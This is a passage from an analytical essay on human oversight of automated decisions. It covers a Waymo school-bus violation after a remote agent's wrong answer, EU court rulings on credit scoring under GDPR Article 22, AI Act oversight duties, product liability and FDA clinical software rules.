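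An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

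Unlike in San Francisco, where answers were lacking, an agent was available here, and the system worked as Waymo intended except that the answer was wrong. NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the agent's reason for saying no or the car's level of confidence. We can still use invented numbers to illustrate how much a "No" should have counted. Suppose the car put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and agents get such questions right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 buses like this one, 900 would have active signals, and agents would wrongly say no to 45 of them. They would rightly say no to 95 of the other 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 45 out of 140, or 32%. If the car had started at 50%, the chance after a "No" would be 5%.

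Neither figure is low enough to drive past a bus that may be loading children. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 1%. If that chance starts at 90%, an agent's "No" justifies driving on only if the agent is wrong less than once in 900 answers. With a less reliable agent, the car should wait whatever the answer is, so asking has no value. Waiting would also have shown when it was safe to go, because the bus would have folded in its arms once the children were on board.

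Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces earlier cases of the company's cars passing school buses to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, drove on because the system determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The car on East Oltorf Street committed the same violation for a different reason, since it did stop and moved only after the agent replied.

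The NTSB hasn't yet announced a probable cause for the January incident. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, began examining whether the 2025 update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). However, a car is cited only if someone catches it, and Austin's cases were discovered largely because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles.

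### Who decided

Waymo's letter to Markey says that its software is responsible for all real-time driving and decision-making. In Austin, the software did make the final decision, since it could have rejected the remote agent's reply. But the car waited for that reply before driving off. If a "Yes" would have kept it in place, the remote agent's answer determined the outcome, and the agent had more influence than most users have when they approve a coding agent's commands out of habit. Waymo had also chosen to let a single "No" release a car from a stop that protects children.

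The cars in San Francisco were following a rule to wait for a reply, and no person decided which car would block which street. Waymo had chosen that rule, the number of agents, and when to suspend the service. The company accepted part of the blame at the hearing, where Cooper took full responsibility for its failures to communicate with the city. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," he said, as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing a month earlier, Waymo had told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address.

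Some of the work fell to the city's emergency responders, who had never agreed to it. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, said they had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The system in effect defers to them as a last resort, as when a dispatcher spends 53 minutes on hold or a firefighter pushes a car out of the way.

The agents also risk becoming a *moral crumple zone*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Two days after NTSB published its preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).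 NTSB had not determined this, and the article itself says the investigation is continuing.

The headline is partly right, because the agent did give a wrong answer, and a right one would probably have prevented the violation. But the agent didn't choose the wording of the question or the rule that one answer was enough. Agents also see a car only when it requests help, whereas laws on human oversight are usually written for overseers who can watch a system and step in. A report from Senator Edward Markey's office calls the role of remote operators "important and little-understood", and people who don't understand it may easily overestimate how much control the operators have. So far, the authorities haven't blamed the agent, and NHTSA is examining Waymo's cars and whether its software update is adequate.

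In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman puts the responsibility on the company and the regulators. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, but Waymo refused. Koopman wants clear criteria for when a company must stop operating after its cars repeatedly break a traffic law. His rough estimate is that Waymo's record with school buses may be ten times as bad as that of human drivers.

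Waymo's defenders point to its overall safety, which the company puts at 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 127 million miles in the same areas. Austin's school district has also recorded thousands of drivers illegally passing its buses, and nearly all of them were human, including five of the six on East Oltorf Street. The school district's counts don't contradict Koopman, because human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars and his estimate is about how often each kind of driver offends. A better crash record also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place.

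Koopman notes that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo has faced no obvious penalty from the state. He suggests a points system for driverless fleets, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or to avoid certain situations. Under such a system, a mistake would count the same on the company's record whether the software or a remote agent had made it.

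## When the law treats a score as the decision

Waymo says its software makes every driving decision, even when a car acts on a remote agent's answer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score, the probability that a person will meet future payments. Unlike Waymo, it argued that the lenders, not its software, decide who gets a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision about the applicant if the lender relies heavily on it.

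### A refused loan

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

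SCHUFA scores a person by placing her in a group with similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as the group has. A lender using even a perfectly calibrated score can therefore refuse people who would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns €60 on a loan the borrower repays and loses €940 on one she doesn't. By Chow's reasoning, it should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 94%. If it refuses 100 applicants with scores of 92%, about 92 of them would have repaid. The rule makes financial sense for the lender, but each of those 92 has good reason to ask why she was placed in that group.

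The law in question is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court went through the three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court found the concept broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
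2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The effect must be significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, because it hadn't made the decision. The bank might owe her one but couldn't provide it, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Because the work was split between two companies, she couldn't have used her rights against either.

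The ruling applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court set no percentage for what counts as "strongly". The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another court could find that a particular lender gives real weight to other evidence.

Counting how often a lender follows the score wouldn't show whether the score determines its decisions. Two banks might each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. At one, a clerk reads about each applicant's income and debts and would have refused the same 95 without the score. At the other, the clerk looks only at the score. To tell them apart, an investigator could change only the scores in the files and see whether each clerk's decisions change.

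### What the applicant can demand

If the score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains. Even when an exception applies, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the scoring, the safeguards must also include appropriate statistical methods and steps to minimise the risk of error.

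These rights now apply to the agency as well as the lender. That helps an applicant whose score is based on a false record, since the agency can correct the record. It helps less if the record is accurate and the problem is the lender's threshold, because a reviewer at the agency can't grant a loan.

The applicant can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

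That court had appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of the scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice instead held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of how the process worked and why it had this result, in a form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

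The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far the result would have changed with different data. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that her score was 92%, that it would have been 95% if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, and that a late payment made no difference. She could then correct a wrong date, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator to assess, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

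A right to an explanation is of limited use to someone who needs a phone soon, because enforcing it can take years. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already told her enough, and this judgment came more than five years after that court decision.

### Token reviews and changes to Article 22

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but only if that person has real influence over it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, cites guidelines from European data protection authorities that require meaningful involvement, "not a token review", so a person who approves every score doesn't meet the standard.

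In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking the rule. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber hadn't properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review. Its investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

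Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by the member states had dropped that change.

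A version of it was back by June 2026, in a leaked draft from the Council of the European Union (2026), where the member states negotiate. The draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract, and so use the contract exception, even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make the exception much easier to use, since a bank clerk can nearly always assess a loan. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

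The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version. Rijo writes that since 5 February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

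### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 mostly helps people after a decision, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build and use certain systems. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices.

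The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The instructions must state that level, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

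Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as a bank that uses credit-scoring software. The bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also tell applicants that the software is involved in decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's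 role in certain harmful decisions. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a clerk reads the score and then refuses the applicant.

Neither the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires a system to report the uncertainty of a single output. The accuracy figure in the instructions describes the system as a whole. If software is right 90% of the time, one output may have a 99% chance of being right and another only 55%, but the overseer has the same 90% figure for both. Article 14 of the AI Act lets her disregard either output, but she can't tell from that figure which is more doubtful.

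A related gap is that a credit score, though itself a probability, doesn't show how much data it is based on. An agency may give the same 92% to an applicant with twenty years of payment records and to another about whom it knows only her age and address. The second score could have a much wider credible interval, but the agency doesn't have to report one. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the second applicant can at least find out which of her data the agency used, and so how little there was.

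A provider could add a confidence score to each output to help overseers interpret it. Requiring this wouldn't guarantee better oversight, since in several of the experiments on displayed uncertainty, people rejected right answers along with wrong ones. But it would give deployers a number they could check against outcomes and use to decide which cases need careful review.

### Who pays for harm

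The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and states that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proving this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely.

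The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone denied a loan because of a faulty score can't claim under it. They would have to rely on national law or on the GDPR's right to compensation, which requires an infringement of the GDPR.

| Harm | Main legal route | Who may have to pay |
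|---|---|---|
| An unlawful automated decision costs someone a loan | GDPR | Credit agency, lender or both |
| Defective software misses a disease and the patient suffers harm | Product Liability Directive | Software maker |
| A doctor uses sound software carelessly and harms a patient | National negligence law | Doctor or hospital |

The second and third cases can be hard to tell apart. Screening software with a sensitivity of 87% misses 13 of every 100 patients who have the disease, even when it works as the maker stated, so one missed case doesn't prove a defect. Courts will have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from such software. A record of the software's confidence could matter as evidence. If the software cleared a patient at 51% confidence without alerting anyone, the patient could argue that the missing alert was the defect. A warning wouldn't necessarily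 protect the maker either, because according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

In 2022, the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed, subject to conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Someone who blames a bank or hospital for using AI carelessly must therefore prove the connection under national rules, which differ between countries. (The maker of the autonomous eye-screening device accepted liability by contract, so its customers depend less on these rules.)

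### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can be exempt from medical device regulation if clinicians can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

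The test depends on what the clinician can check, whether or not she does so. Nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the software explain its logic in plain language, describe the data behind it, and point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The last of these comes close to reporting the uncertainty of a single output. The FDA also doesn't consider a review realistic when a decision is too urgent to allow time for one.

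The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician may then see no alternative to compare it with, although she can still examine the reasons for it.

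In the United States, a clinician's check of software's recommendations can replace the FDA's review of the software, unless the software analyses images such as mammograms or photographs of the retina. If clinicians don't really check the recommendations, there may be no other safeguard before patients are affected. The European AI Act requires human oversight in addition to duties about accuracy and testing.

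### Control or blame

Supporters of oversight duties argue that a person can notice what the software has missed and can answer to those affected. The MASAI breast-screening trial is good evidence for this, because its radiologists used the AI's score to find more cancers without simply following it. In the Uber case, drivers lost their income without anyone adequately checking whether the software was right.

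Critics reply that a person can be responsible for a decision they had little influence over, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code approved a dangerous command they could have refused. Legal risks can also discourage people from overruling an AI. As the mock jury study suggests, a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may be judged more harshly for it, while one who follows the AI when it is wrong can at least point to its advice.

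The Product Liability Directive removes part of this problem. If defective software and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the maker can't use the doctor's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. But the maker may still be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law, and the Directive doesn't protect the doctor's reputation.

The people in the two sets of evidence worked under very different conditions. MASAI's radiologists had the images in front of them, years of training and a consensus meeting for difficult cases. Anthropic's testers had to judge one command after another in a project that wasn't theirs. Article 26 requires reviewers to have the radiologists' kind of competence and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A bank could appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority and give her 400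 refusals a day, which leaves about 70 seconds for each.

The critics are therefore right about many arrangements the law appears to permit, though not about oversight in general. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software wouldn't reliably identify the bad arrangements. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. One reviewer reads the files and overturns 50 refusals, 40 of which were wrong. Another also overturns 50, by reversing every twentieth refusal without reading the file, but only about five of those were wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%. A regulator could tell them apart by planting known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did, and counting how many each reviewer catches.
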